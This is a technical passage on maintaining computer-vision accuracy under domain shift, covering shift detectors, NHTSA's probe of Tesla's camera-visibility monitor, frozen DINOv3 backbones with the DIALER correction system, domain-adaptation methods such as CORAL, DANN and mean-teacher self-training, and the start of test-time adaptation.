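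The second signal shows whether the loaded adapters still suit the current scenes. It is the distance from the average of recent embeddings to the nearest loaded adapter's training images, divided by the same distance just after the adapters last changed. A ratio well above 1 means the robot has moved away from the scenes those adapters suit, even if it did so too gradually for the first signal to detect.

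The third signal compares the current mix of predicted object classes with the most similar of up to 50 mixes stored from earlier adaptations. It adds a novelty score, which is the share of the common classes in view that were absent from those stored scenes. If two of eight common classes are new, the novelty score is 0.25.

The detector changes the adapters only when several signals point to a shift. Antonazzi and colleagues report that this reduces the number of adaptations by two orders of magnitude while maintaining accuracy. On a run of 10,000 frames, that would mean about 100 adaptations instead of 10,000. Adapting on a timer, every hundredth frame, would give the same reduction, so the detector's value is in choosing better moments to adapt.

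They argue that detectors that rely on a single indicator, such as prediction uncertainty, saturate quickly and miss gradual changes. Combining signals helps, but all three measure changes in the images or the outputs. If the robot confidently mislabels a glass wall as open floor in a familiar corridor, all three may stay unchanged.

### Tesla's visibility monitor

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras alone to detect the road and other traffic, and the driver must supervise it. When Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021, it developed a "degradation detection system" meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. Such a system must give that warning within seconds, because a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres each second.

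In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. By then the investigation covered nine crashes, including the fatal one. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

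NHTSA's findings so far concern individual crashes. In those it reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's responses, where the monitor had missed the poor visibility or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

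The monitor's safety defect is still only alleged. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2 letter to Tesla, uses the term "alleged defect" for a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately.

Tesla's account is public here mainly through NHTSA's summaries. Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. This falls short of saying that the update would have prevented those three, and it apparently would not have changed the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also notes Tesla's statement in an April 2025 earnings call that a new "direct photon-counting" capability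 eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

The nine crashes cannot show how often the monitor fails, because they came to NHTSA's attention when something went wrong, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many times the monitor warned a driver correctly or raised a false alarm. Tesla also described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

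The July letter asks for the missing figures: the monitor's true and false positives and negatives, its thresholds, and the time from when an obstruction first appears to when the monitor detects it and to when the alert is given. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and what trade-offs followed. Raising a threshold to reduce false alarms can make the monitor miss more real cases. The letter also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even if the monitor detects poor visibility correctly, the warning fails if the driver does not notice it.

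Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 questions, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts and false detections. The monitor's error counts were still due on August 12. As of December 5, 2026, NHTSA had neither announced a recall nor closed the investigation.

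## Using a large pretrained model without updating it

An operator who has confirmed a loss of accuracy can replace the small specialised network with a foundation model that handles changed images better. An engineer trains a small classifier on top of the foundation model before launch, and nobody updates either part afterwards. The edge server then uses no computing power for retraining, and no faulty update can make the model worse.

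### From domain generalisation to broad pretraining

Researchers first tried to make models robust by changing how they were trained. In domain generalisation, a model trains on labelled images from several domains and must work in a new one without having seen any images from it. Many methods are designed to learn features that stay the same across the training domains. One penalises the network when the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the domains' embeddings is large.

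*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such methods with ordinary training on seven datasets, a testbed called DomainBed. Every method had the same networks and the same number of tuning attempts, and the study trained 45,900 networks. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. On Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images, ordinary training reached 47.2% at unseen locations and the MMD method 49.3%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Ordinary training also beat earlier published results, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute mainly to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning.

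Foundation models are trained on a very wide range of images. If these include streets in snow, at night and from above, a particular camera's images of a snowy night will differ less from the training data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the mix of visual domains in training and found that diversity was critical for generalising to new ones. However, including a domain did not always help the model recognise classes that were missing from it. Pretraining on images of cars at night may therefore do little to help a model recognise trams at night.

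Broad pretraining also makes robustness harder to measure. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that the pretraining data often contain the domains used for testing. A benchmark score can then overstate how well the model will work at an unusual site, such as one with a thermal camera.

### How much robustness a small network inherits

The largest DINOv3 model has 7 billion weights and needs about 300 times as much computation per image as the smallest, DINOv3-S. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) produced the smaller models by distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to produce outputs that resemble those of the large model (the teacher), whose weights stay fixed. This takes no human labels, so the student can learn from the same broad range of images as the teacher.

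The table gives accuracy in percent on ordinary photographs, on drawings and other artistic renditions of the same classes (ImageNet-R), and on deliberately difficult photographs (ObjectNet). The two ConvNeXt networks have the same architecture. They received smaller images than the other two, so only comparisons within each pair are fair.

| Network | Weights | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | Difficult photographs |
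|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, trained on labels | 89 million | 89.3 | 57.3 | 53.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, distilled | 89 million | 88.5 | 77.2 | 56.2 |
| DINOv3-S, distilled | 21 million | 87.0 | 60.4 | 50.9 |
| DINOv3-L, distilled | 300 million | 90.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 |

The distilled ConvNeXt-B was less than a point less accurate than the undistilled version on ordinary photographs and 20 points more accurate on renditions. It was also trained on far more images, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the teacher from that of the data.

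DINOv3-S is only 3 points behind DINOv3-L on ordinary photographs, but 28 points behind on renditions and 24 on difficult photographs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor measure of how much robustness a small model lacks. Siméoni and colleagues conclude that distillation loses little or no quality, but they base this on a student with 840 million weights.

For even smaller detectors, *Infrared Object Detection with Ultra Small ConvNets* (2025) reports that below a capacity threshold, pretraining alone does not reliably overcome a shift. Newer pretraining does not always help small networks either. In *Track-On2* (2025), which follows points through video, DINOv3-S did slightly worse than the DINOv2 model of the same size.

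### What "frozen" means

"Frozen" usually refers to the backbone, the part of the network that computes the embedding. An engineer still has to train the head, the final part that turns embeddings into outputs, on labelled images. The simplest head computes one score per class from the embedding f and picks the class with the highest score:

score for class c = w_c · f + b_c

With a 384-number DINOv3-S embedding and six classes, this head has 6 × (384 + 1) = 2,310 parameters, compared with 21 million in the backbone. A detector needs a much larger head because it must also draw a box around each object. Siméoni and colleagues trained one with 100 million parameters.

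A system with a frozen backbone still depends on its labelled training images, even if the backbone was pretrained on images of every kind of vehicle. The mix of classes in those labelled images biases the system's predictions for ambiguous objects.

Freezing the backbone also prevents catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new images erases what a network learned from old ones. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* keeps DINOv3-S frozen for this reason.

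### DINOv3-S against four retraining systems

In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues compared a frozen DINOv3-S with four systems that keep retraining a small network. They used street scenes from the driving datasets Cityscapes, BDD100K, NuImages and D2City. They cropped each annotated object out of its frame, assigned it to one of six classes (person, car, bicycle, motorcycle, bus or truck) and kept the crops in time order. They prepared the models on the first half of each stream and tested them on the second.

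The four competing systems, Ekya, AdaInf, RECL and MOCHA, all retrain a ResNet-18 during use, with labels from a larger teacher model. RECL and MOCHA also reuse earlier models. Each system ran on an Nvidia RTX 3090 and processed one, two, four or eight streams at 60 crops per second per stream.

The frozen model's average accuracy was 88.8%, whatever the number of streams. It was up to 16% more accurate than the retraining systems and used 47% to 89% less GPU time. With one stream, it needed 1.5 GB of GPU memory, while the retraining systems needed 3.7 to 4.9 GB.

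The retraining systems became less accurate as streams were added, because classifying the crops left less GPU time for retraining. The 16% advantage therefore probably comes from the GPU being heavily loaded, and should be smaller for an operator who retrains on a separate machine. The set-up also put MOCHA at a disadvantage, because MOCHA normally does part of its work in the cloud.

### The trucks behind the average

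The frozen model correctly classified 98.4% of cars and 95.5% of people, but 73.1% of buses, 67.2% of motorcycles, 66.8% of bicycles and 53.8% of trucks. Its balanced accuracy was 75.8%. It misclassified 41.0% of trucks and 23.8% of buses as cars, but only 0.5% of cars as trucks.

Suppose 950 cars and 50 trucks pass a camera. At these rates, the model labels about 27 of the trucks correctly and mistakes about 5 cars for trucks, so it counts 32 trucks instead of 50. Mislabeling 41% of the trucks as cars lowers overall accuracy by only about 2 points, so an operator who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss an error that makes the truck count useless.

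The published figures are not fully consistent. With these class accuracies, an average of 88.8% would require the four rare classes to make up about 24% of the objects, but Ryu and colleagues report that each typically makes up less than 5%. They may have weighted the streams differently in the two calculations. They report accuracy by class only for the frozen model, so the experiment does not show whether a retrained model classifies trucks any better.

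### Correcting rare classes in stages

DIALER, the system that Ryu and colleagues built to reduce these errors, leaves DINOv3-S frozen and uses the GPU time that retraining would have taken. Before launch, it runs the model on labelled public images, groups them into clusters with similar embeddings and finds the common confusions in each cluster. For each one, such as trucks mistaken for cars, it trains an adapter A, a small network that shifts the embedding:

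f′ = f + A(f)

The original head then classifies f′ instead of f. DIALER also trains refinement models, which process the image again and are slower. It uses labelled images to set how strong the evidence must be before either kind of correction can change a label.

During use, DIALER accepts confident predictions as they are, so it does not correct a truck that the model confidently labels "car". If the model labels a crop "car" with low confidence, DIALER finds the cluster that matches the crop's embedding and runs that cluster's adapters. This takes little compute because the embedding already exists. DIALER then applies up to two refinement stages. The server has one second for each batch of 60 crops, so DIALER skips any stage that it predicts will finish too late and keeps the latest label.

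Across the four streams, accuracy on rare classes rose from 61.0% to 75.0%. Ryu and colleagues describe the gain as "up to 14.0%", although it ranged from 9.5 to 15.5 points on individual streams. The adapters alone raised accuracy on trucks from 53.8% to 71.5%, and the two refinement stages added only one more point. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on cars and 0.4 points on people.

Three simpler corrections gained between 3.4 and 6.0 points under the same limit on harm to the common classes. The comparison leaves out the even simpler option of giving rare classes more weight when training the head. This could correctly classify some of the missed trucks, but it would also mislabel more cars as trucks.

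Most of the gain remained with up to 13 streams on the RTX 3090, but 10.7% of batches missed the deadline with 12 streams. A Jetson Orin NX, a small edge computer, could handle only two streams of 30 crops per second. Many real streams also produce more crops per second than the ones tested. A camera that shows 20 objects at ten frames per second produces 200 crops per second, more than three of the streams in the main test combined.

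### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment is good evidence for choosing DINOv3-S over a ResNet-18 that has to retrain on a busy GPU. It does not show that updating is unnecessary, because DINOv3-S is also newer, larger and pretrained on far more images. A more direct test would retrain a copy of DINOv3-S, or just its head, on the same streams and compare it with the frozen original.

Cropping also makes the task easier. Annotators had already found every object, so the test doesn't measure whether a detector would miss a pedestrian in fog. The footage comes from many drives through many streets, whereas a fixed camera films one place for months from a height unusual in driving data. Ryu and colleagues say retraining still has a role when new classes appear or the images drift too far from those used to prepare the corrections.

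In a test on full frames with a frozen detector, DIALER raised average precision on the rare classes from 42.4 to 49.2 (out of 100, at an overlap threshold of 0.5). It changed only the class labels, so it could not recover objects that the detector had missed. The test did not include the retraining systems.

### Full detection under shift

Frozen backbones can work well for full detection when they are very large. Siméoni and colleagues put their 100-million-weight detection head on the frozen 7-billion-weight DINOv3. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the resulting detector scored 65.6 mAP, against 65.3 for a fully trained competitor. On COCO-O, which has the same classes under six kinds of shift, it scored 66.4, against 64.0 for the competitor. The backbone is far too large for most edge servers.

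Bad weather still causes large losses of accuracy. In *GIFT* (2026), a detector with a frozen EVA-02 backbone of about 300 million weights scored 63.0 mAP on sunny days and 27.3 on rainy nights. Adding the method's trainable parts raised both scores by 8.6 points, to 71.6 and 35.9, so the gap between them stayed at 35.7 points. Some of that gap may be due to poor visibility on rainy nights, and a comparison with a reference model trained on such nights would show how much.

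The head may cause part of the loss of accuracy. *VFM⁴SDG* (2026) found that as images became darker, foggier or rainier, objects remained distinct from the background in DINOv3's embeddings, while widely used DETR-type detectors increasingly confused the two.

The choice of foundation model also matters. *Beyond Classification* (2026) tested detectors of dividing cells on microscope images from a new domain. The best frozen foundation model had an F1 score of 0.735, while the worst combination with a frozen foundation model scored 0.395. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored 0.719 on the new domain and was ahead on images from the training domain.

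### Traffic cameras in another city

The 2026 AI City Challenge came closer to a traffic-camera operator's situation. Teams trained detectors for ten classes on surveillance images from one city. The organisers then tested the detectors on a hidden mixture of images from that city and another, whose images the teams never saw. *DRAFE* (Agbobli, Agorku and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,374 training images and 14,868 test images.

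Kim (2026), in *Frozen High-Resolution Inference for Cross-City Object Detection*, trained a whole detector, including its small DINOv2 backbone, on the first city and then left it unchanged, which is what "frozen" means here. The detector scored 76.7 mAP on validation images from that city but 32.7 on the hidden test. The organisers gave no separate test scores for the two cities, so the loss in the new city alone is unknown.

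Giving the same detector images with 2.5 times as many pixels raised its hidden score to 36.5. Kim also fine-tuned the detector on larger images from the first city. Its validation score rose to 78.9, but its hidden score was only 34.7. Kim warns that the fine-tuned version had a stricter confidence threshold (0.05 instead of 0.01), which probably lowered its score. The effect may be small, since the winning team gained only 0.1 points by lowering its threshold from 0.05 to 0.02.

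That team describes its work in *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (Pham, Ho and colleagues, 2026). The table shows how the team's hidden score rose as they changed the detector. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Detector | mAP |
|---|---|
| Smallest version, eight epochs | 23.2 |
| Smallest version, one epoch | 26.7 |
| Largest version with larger images, one epoch | 34.3 |
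| Five epochs with slightly varied training images | 39.3 |
| Extra pretraining on other traffic datasets | 42.0 |
| Much larger images in use, lower confidence threshold | 46.3 |
| Larger images in training as well | 47.5 |

Training longer on one city could reduce accuracy. The smallest detector scored 3.5 points lower after eight epochs than after one, and the largest also got worse beyond five. Pham and colleagues report that accuracy rose steadily with more traffic pretraining data, but on the full test the model pretrained on their smallest set scored 42.3, slightly higher than the one pretrained on the largest. With one run per setting, such a small difference could be due to chance. Using larger images at inference added about 4 points without changing the weights, though it requires much more computation per frame.

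A detector built on a slightly larger relative of DINOv3-S came seventh with 38.8. A recent foundation model therefore does not guarantee a good result in a new city, though the teams' training methods differed too much for this to be a fair test of the backbone.

General pretraining can also be inadequate for a single fixed camera. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) reports that a detector pretrained on COCO placed boxes less precisely in images from roadside cameras, which view traffic from above and often cut vehicles off at the edge of the frame. Fine-tuning the detector on real roadside images improved their placement.

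None of these experiments compares a frozen backbone with a retrained copy of itself over months of video from a fixed camera. An operator can make that comparison with the next-interval test described earlier, reporting scores for trucks and buses separately.

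## Adapting to a new camera from unlabelled footage before it goes live

The AI City teams had to prepare a detector for a second city without seeing any images from it. An operator who installs a new camera can usually record hours or days of footage before anyone relies on the camera's output. The footage is unlabelled, but it shows the new viewpoint, background and light.

Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model on labelled source images and unlabelled target footage. The engineer does this once, offline, and deploys the model with fixed weights, whereas test-time adaptation, covered in the next section, keeps updating the model during use. To measure how much the footage helped, the engineer compares the adapted model with a source-only model, trained on the same labelled images without the target footage. Comparing the adapted model with a reference model shows how much further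 it could improve.

### Matching feature statistics

Correlation alignment, or CORAL, changes the source embeddings so that their numbers, called features, vary together as they do in the target footage. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give the example of Western films, in which most people wear hats. A feature that responds to heads and one that responds to hats then tend to be high together, which a classifier trained on other films has not learned. The method has four steps:

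1. Compute embeddings for the source and target images, and rescale every feature to mean 0 and variance 1 within each domain.
2. Compute the covariance matrices C_S and C_T, which record how each pair of features varies together in the source and the target. Add a small constant to the diagonals for numerical stability.
3. Multiply the source embeddings by C_S^(−1/2), which removes the source correlations, and then by C_T^(1/2), which puts in the target ones.
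4. Train a classifier on the transformed source embeddings with their original labels, and use it on the target embeddings.

Suppose the head and hat features are uncorrelated in the source and have a correlation of 0.8 in the target. Without the small constant, C_T^(1/2) has 0.89 on the diagonal and 0.45 elsewhere. A source image with a head value of 1 and a hat value of 0 becomes (0.89, 0.45), so the classifier now trains on bare heads with a nonzero hat value.

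Sun and colleagues used the hand-designed features of the time to train a classifier on photographs from a digital SLR camera, then tested it on webcam images. CORAL raised accuracy from 56.4% to 85.9%, the largest gain among 12 pairs of domains. Average accuracy across the pairs rose from 37.8% to 46.7%. In a later test on the same two cameras, with a neural network, more training images and 31 classes instead of 10, accuracy was already 95.4% without adaptation, and a version called Deep CORAL raised it only to 95.7%. Better features had apparently removed most of the difference between the two cameras.

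Deep CORAL trains the network itself to reduce the difference between the covariance matrices. For d features, it adds this term to the usual classification loss:

CORAL loss = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / 4d²

The double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. The classification loss is still needed, because otherwise a network could reduce the CORAL loss to zero by giving every image the same embedding.

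### Training against a domain classifier

Two sets of embeddings can have the same means and correlations and still differ. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) is meant to remove any difference that a second network can detect. *Incremental Unsupervised Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2020) describes its three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into an embedding, a label classifier predicts the object's class from the embedding, and a domain classifier predicts whether the embedding came from a source or a target image. The domain classifier needs no human labels, because the camera that took each image is already known.

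Each training step works as follows:

1. The program feeds a mixture of source and target images through the feature extractor.
2. The label classifier learns from the source images, which have labels, while the domain classifier learns from both kinds.
3. The program works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. Between the domain classifier and the feature extractor, it multiplies this correction by −λ, where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the alignment.

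Because of the changed sign, the domain classifier becomes better at telling the domains apart while the extractor changes in the direction that makes this harder. The extractor therefore minimises:

classification loss − λ × domain loss

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the original paper, says that the features become both useful for classification and similar across domains. The engineer then discards the domain classifier and uses the feature extractor and label classifier on target images. If training succeeds, the domain classifier does no better than chance. That does not prove that the features of target vehicles resemble those of source vehicles, because the domain classifier is not given class labels.

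### Learning from a moving-average teacher

Self-training gives the target images pseudo-labels. In the methods that Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024), in *Align and Distill*, compare for object detection, the teacher is a smoothed copy of the student rather than a larger model:

1. Train a detector on labelled source images, then copy its weights to both the teacher and the student.
2. Show the teacher a lightly altered version of a target image, for example a flipped one. Keep the boxes with a confidence above a threshold such as 0.8 as pseudo-labels.
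3. Show the student a heavily altered version, with changed colours and erased patches, and train it to give the same boxes. Train it on labelled source images at the same time.
4. Update every teacher weight with the formula below, and return to step 2.

new teacher weight = α × old teacher weight + (1 − α) × student weight

With α = 0.999, each step moves the teacher's weights only a thousandth of the way toward the student's, so one bad batch affects the teacher much less than the student. In the teacher's average, the student's weights from 693 steps ago count half as much as its current ones. After training, the engineer keeps the teacher.

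Heavily altering the student's images matters because a student that gets the same image as the teacher has little left to learn. Kay and colleagues adapted a detector from clear streets to foggy ones. Average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5 was 52.6 when the student's images were only flipped and resized, below the source-only model's 59.1. It was 63.1 when the images also had changed colours and erased patches.

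The labelled source images are just as important. In a test without them, the score fell from 64.5 to 59.3, about the same as the source-only model's. Adaptation is therefore harder for a site that isn't allowed to keep the source images, perhaps for privacy reasons. *Simplifying Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) reports that most methods for this situation also use a moving-average teacher.

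### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give an upper limit on a classifier's error in the target domain. For two classes and a family of possible classifiers, such as all the settings of one network's weights, it is:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + J

The source error is the share of source images that the classifier gets wrong. The divergence d measures how much the source and target images differ, based on how often pairs of classifiers in this family disagree. Each pair has one disagreement rate on source images and another on target images, and ½d is the largest gap between these rates over all pairs. The joint error J is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach.

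To prove the bound, let h be the trained classifier and h* the one that reaches J. On target images, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on target images than on source images, and on source images they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

With a source error of 5%, a ½d of 8 points and a J of 4 points, the target error is at most 17%. An engineer can measure the source error with labels and estimate d without them, but estimating J requires target labels. CORAL and DANN try to reduce the first two terms. They also change the embedding the classifier relies on, which can raise J without anyone noticing.

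### When matched features force mistakes

Suppose vehicles make up 50% of the objects in the source images and 10% at the new camera, and all other objects are people. Suppose also that alignment has worked perfectly, so the embeddings have the same distribution in both domains. The classifier uses only the embedding, so it must label the same share q of objects "vehicle" in both.

Let a be the share of all objects that are people labelled "vehicle", and b the share that are vehicles labelled "person". Then q equals the true share of vehicles plus a − b. The error rate is a + b, which can never be smaller than the difference between q and the true share. Therefore:

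source error + target error ≥ |q − 0.5| + |q − 0.1| ≥ 0.4

The error rates on the source images and at the new camera sum to at least 40 percentage points, whatever the network or the amount of footage. If the classifier is perfect on the source images, it labels 500 of every 1,000 objects at the new camera "vehicle". Only 100 of the 1,000 are vehicles, so it mislabels at least 400 people, whereas labelling everything "person" would produce only 100 errors.

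Alignment has reduced d in the bound to zero but raised J to at least 40 points. Before alignment, J could have been zero, because people and vehicles may be easy to tell apart at both cameras.

Real alignment is never perfect, which weakens the result. If the predicted shares can differ by 10 points, the error rates must still sum to at least 30 points. The proof does not strictly apply to CORAL, which matches only means and covariances. For example, a single feature might be 1 for vehicles and 0 for people. After CORAL's rescaling, it is 1 for vehicles and −1 for people in the source, and 3 for vehicles and −0.33 for people at the new camera. A threshold of 0 separates vehicles from people in both domains.

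One remedy is to choose source images for the alignment step that match the target's class mix, here 10% vehicles. Counting a few hundred objects by hand is a safer way to estimate that mix than the confusion-matrix method, which is unreliable at a new camera because each class may look different there.

Alignment is especially risky for rare classes. Deshmukh and colleagues explain in their April 2026 survey that common classes and background dominate the alignment, which can pull a rare class's features towards those of the majority. Aligning each class separately would avoid this, but it requires pseudo-labels, which are least accurate for rare classes.

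### What a detector adds

Many detectors first propose regions of the frame and then classify them. If no proposed region covers a pedestrian in the new camera's footage, adapting the classification stage will not help the detector find that pedestrian.

Most of a street image is background, so aligning whole images mainly matches asphalt, walls and sky, and can make objects harder to distinguish from the background. The part of the detector that places the boxes is also sensitive to the scale of the features, which alignment can distort. Deshmukh and colleagues suspect that many methods improve classification while making box placement worse.

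Missed objects also affect self-training. When the teacher misses a distant cyclist, the pseudo-labels mark that part of the image as background, and the student learns to miss cyclists too.

Ben-David and colleagues' bound does not directly apply to detectors. It bounds an error rate averaged over images, whereas mAP depends on how the detector ranks all its boxes. It also assumes a fixed input distribution, but a detector's proposals determine the input to its final stage, so that input changes during adaptation.

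### Fairer baselines, smaller gains

Earlier papers had reported that adaptation doubled the accuracy of source-only detectors and beat reference models trained on target labels. Kay and colleagues found these comparisons unfair because the adapted detectors had been trained with stronger image alterations and weight averaging, neither of which requires target images. Training the source-only detector with both raised its score in fog by 7.2 points.

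With equal training, none of the five re-implemented earlier methods beat the reference model on any of three tasks. When adapting from video-game images to real streets, all five did worse than the source-only model.

In a separate experiment, Kay and colleagues added alignment and self-training one at a time, again for foggy streets:

| Training | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Source images only | 59.1 |
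| With adversarial alignment | 61.7 |
| With self-training | 63.7 |
| With both | 63.9 |

Alignment adds almost nothing once self-training is in place, so the researchers who tested this left it out of their own method, ALDI++. The foggy images are also an easy case because they are the original street photographs with synthetic fog added. The class mix and object positions stay the same, so the problem of the 50% and 10% vehicle shares does not arise.

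The third task is closer to installing a new camera. It uses sonar video from two river sites, where the detector has to find salmon. ALDI++ came within 0.9 points of the reference model, and its lead over the best earlier method was only 0.6 points. (The paper's list of contributions gives this lead as 2.0.)

This result is better than one might expect from Deshmukh and colleagues' survey. They classify about 60 methods, most of which rely on alignment and assume the same classes in both domains. They argue that gains on synthetic images often do not transfer to shifts between real ones. The result and the survey can both be right, since the sonar task has only one class and the mix of object classes therefore cannot change.

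The 2024 experiments also suggest that adaptation helps a better detector less. When Kay and colleagues used stronger pretraining and network designs, the gap between the source-only and reference models narrowed. With the strongest network, only two of the six methods still beat the source-only model in fog. An operator should therefore try a better pretrained model before a more elaborate adaptation method.

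### One hundred fixed cameras

Most of these benchmarks use images from moving cars, but a fixed camera films the same background all day. Zhang and Hoai (2023), in *Object Detection with Self-Supervised Scene Adaptation*, made use of this. For their Scenes100 dataset, they recorded about two hours of live video from each of 100 fixed cameras in 16 countries. They used the first 90 minutes for adaptation and had people and vehicles labelled in frames from the rest. Their method starts from detectors pretrained on COCO and adapts one to each camera:

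1. Two detectors search 27,000 frames and keep every box with a confidence above 0.5.
2. A tracker follows the most confident objects forwards and backwards for up to two seconds, which recovers some that the detectors missed in neighbouring frames.
3. The program merges duplicate boxes. It also copies objects from one frame into another at the same position, where their size and surroundings still fit.
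4. The program averages the pixels outside the boxes to build a picture of the empty scene, and renews it every 90 seconds. The detector receives the difference between the current frame and this picture as a second input.

mAP rose by an average of 3.8 points, from 41.1. Pseudo-labels alone raised it by 0.95 points. Adding the copied objects increased the gain to 1.7 points, and adding the background picture instead increased it to 3.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from the background picture, which would be harder to get from a moving camera.

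A parked car that the detectors never find becomes part of the "empty" background picture, so the second input does not reveal it. The extra processing reduced speed from 17.8 to 11.9 images per second on an Nvidia RTX 4090. Combining the two inputs with less computation allowed 17.3 images per second but gained only 2.3 points with the copied objects.

Two alignment methods lowered mAP by 0.3 and 3.1 points on the same cameras, while earlier self-training methods changed it by between −1.3 and +0.8 points. This is weak evidence against alignment in general, because Zhang and Hoai mostly kept the settings from the original papers and the competing methods had no background picture. The test frames also came from the same recording as the adaptation frames, so the experiment does not show whether a detector adapted on a December afternoon still works at night or in June.

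### Confident mistakes

Adaptation improved detection on average but made it worse at some cameras. At a snowy site, where the original detector already worked well, mAP weighted by class frequency fell from 54.9 to 50.1. Zhang and Hoai attribute the loss to false boxes among the pseudo-labels. At the site where adaptation worked best, the same score rose from 17.6 to 27.2.

A fixed viewpoint can make such errors worse. If the teacher mistakes a litter bin for a person with a confidence of 0.95, the bin can appear with the same wrong label in all 27,000 frames, and the student learns the error thoroughly. A moving average slows this error accumulation but cannot correct it, because the teacher has no information about the target beyond its own predictions.

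Accepting only very confident boxes as pseudo-labels can reduce accuracy. When Zhang and Hoai used pseudo-labels without the copied objects or the background picture, average precision at an overlap of 0.5 rose by 0.5 points with a confidence threshold of 0.5 but fell by 3.0 points with a threshold of 0.9. The stricter threshold probably removed many correct boxes, so the student learned to treat those objects as background.

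An operator can review the most frequent box positions before training. A box labelled "person" that stays in the same spot for 90 minutes is probably around a bin or a sign, and deleting the boxes at that position removes thousands of wrong labels.

### Choosing settings without target labels

Every method has settings to choose, such as the alignment strength, the confidence threshold and the number of training steps. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments, and all earlier published work on adapting detectors, used labelled target images to choose these settings. They therefore regard the published results as an upper bound on what adaptation can achieve without target labels.

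The length of training alone can decide whether adaptation helps. Zhang and Hoai stopped two of the competing methods after 250 steps because longer training made them worse. An operator without target labels would not have known when to stop. Accuracy on source images would not have shown this, since a classifier can be perfect on them and still get 40% of target objects wrong. Perfect alignment caused those errors, so a domain classifier at chance level would not have shown it either.

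Operators who already have labelled footage from other cameras can use it to choose adaptation settings. They treat one camera as if it had no labels, adapt the model to it with several settings, and score the results against the labels they held back. After repeating this for several cameras, they adapt the model to the new camera with the settings that worked most consistently. Zhang and Hoai used the same settings for all 100 cameras and still improved results on average, which suggests that settings can transfer between sites.

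Labelling a sample of images from the new camera is still the only direct way to check that adaptation has not reduced accuracy. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a fall from 84% to 80% requires about 550 independent images, which take about an hour and a half to label at ten seconds each. An operator with that many labels should also consider fine-tuning on some of them.

### One model per camera or one for all

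Zhang and Hoai also trained a single detector on the footage from all 100 cameras. It gained 2.8 points of mAP, about three quarters of the 3.8 points gained with separate detectors. One of the earlier self-training methods did better with a shared detector, gaining 1.7 points instead of 0.8, perhaps because more varied footage made its pseudo-labels less repetitive.

Training the 100 separate detectors took 2 million steps in total (20,000 each), compared with 400,000 for the shared one. The original detector has 60.5 million weights, or about 242 MB at four bytes each. A hundred copies need 24 GB of storage, and a server handling eight cameras must hold eight copies in memory. The server also cannot process frames from different cameras in one batch, which a shared model would allow.

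Separate models also take more work to maintain, since a new object class or a better pretrained detector means repeating all 100 runs and checking each result. Operators can instead share a model within groups of similar cameras, as some continual retraining systems do. Since a separate model gains about one point, it makes most sense for a few important cameras where the shared model does badly.

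## Letting the model adjust itself while it runs

A detector adapted to a new camera on a December afternoon keeps the same weights at night and in June. Test-time adaptation instead changes the model while it is in use. The program receives each batch of images once, without labels, and must return predictions immediately. Most methods also work without the original training images, which suits a site that cannot keep them.

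According to a July 2026 survey by Maharana and colleagues, most work on models that adjust themselves while running addresses covariate shift and assumes that no new classes appear. These methods can help when fog changes the look of a street, but they offer little when a new class of object, such as electric scooters, appears.

### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

The simplest method leaves every trained weight alone. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the features inside the network on a steady scale. For each feature x, such a layer computes:

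x̂ = (x − μ) / σ, and then output = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are weights learned in training. Ordinarily, the layer uses the μ and σ of the training images. To adapt the layer, the program computes them from the current batch instead.

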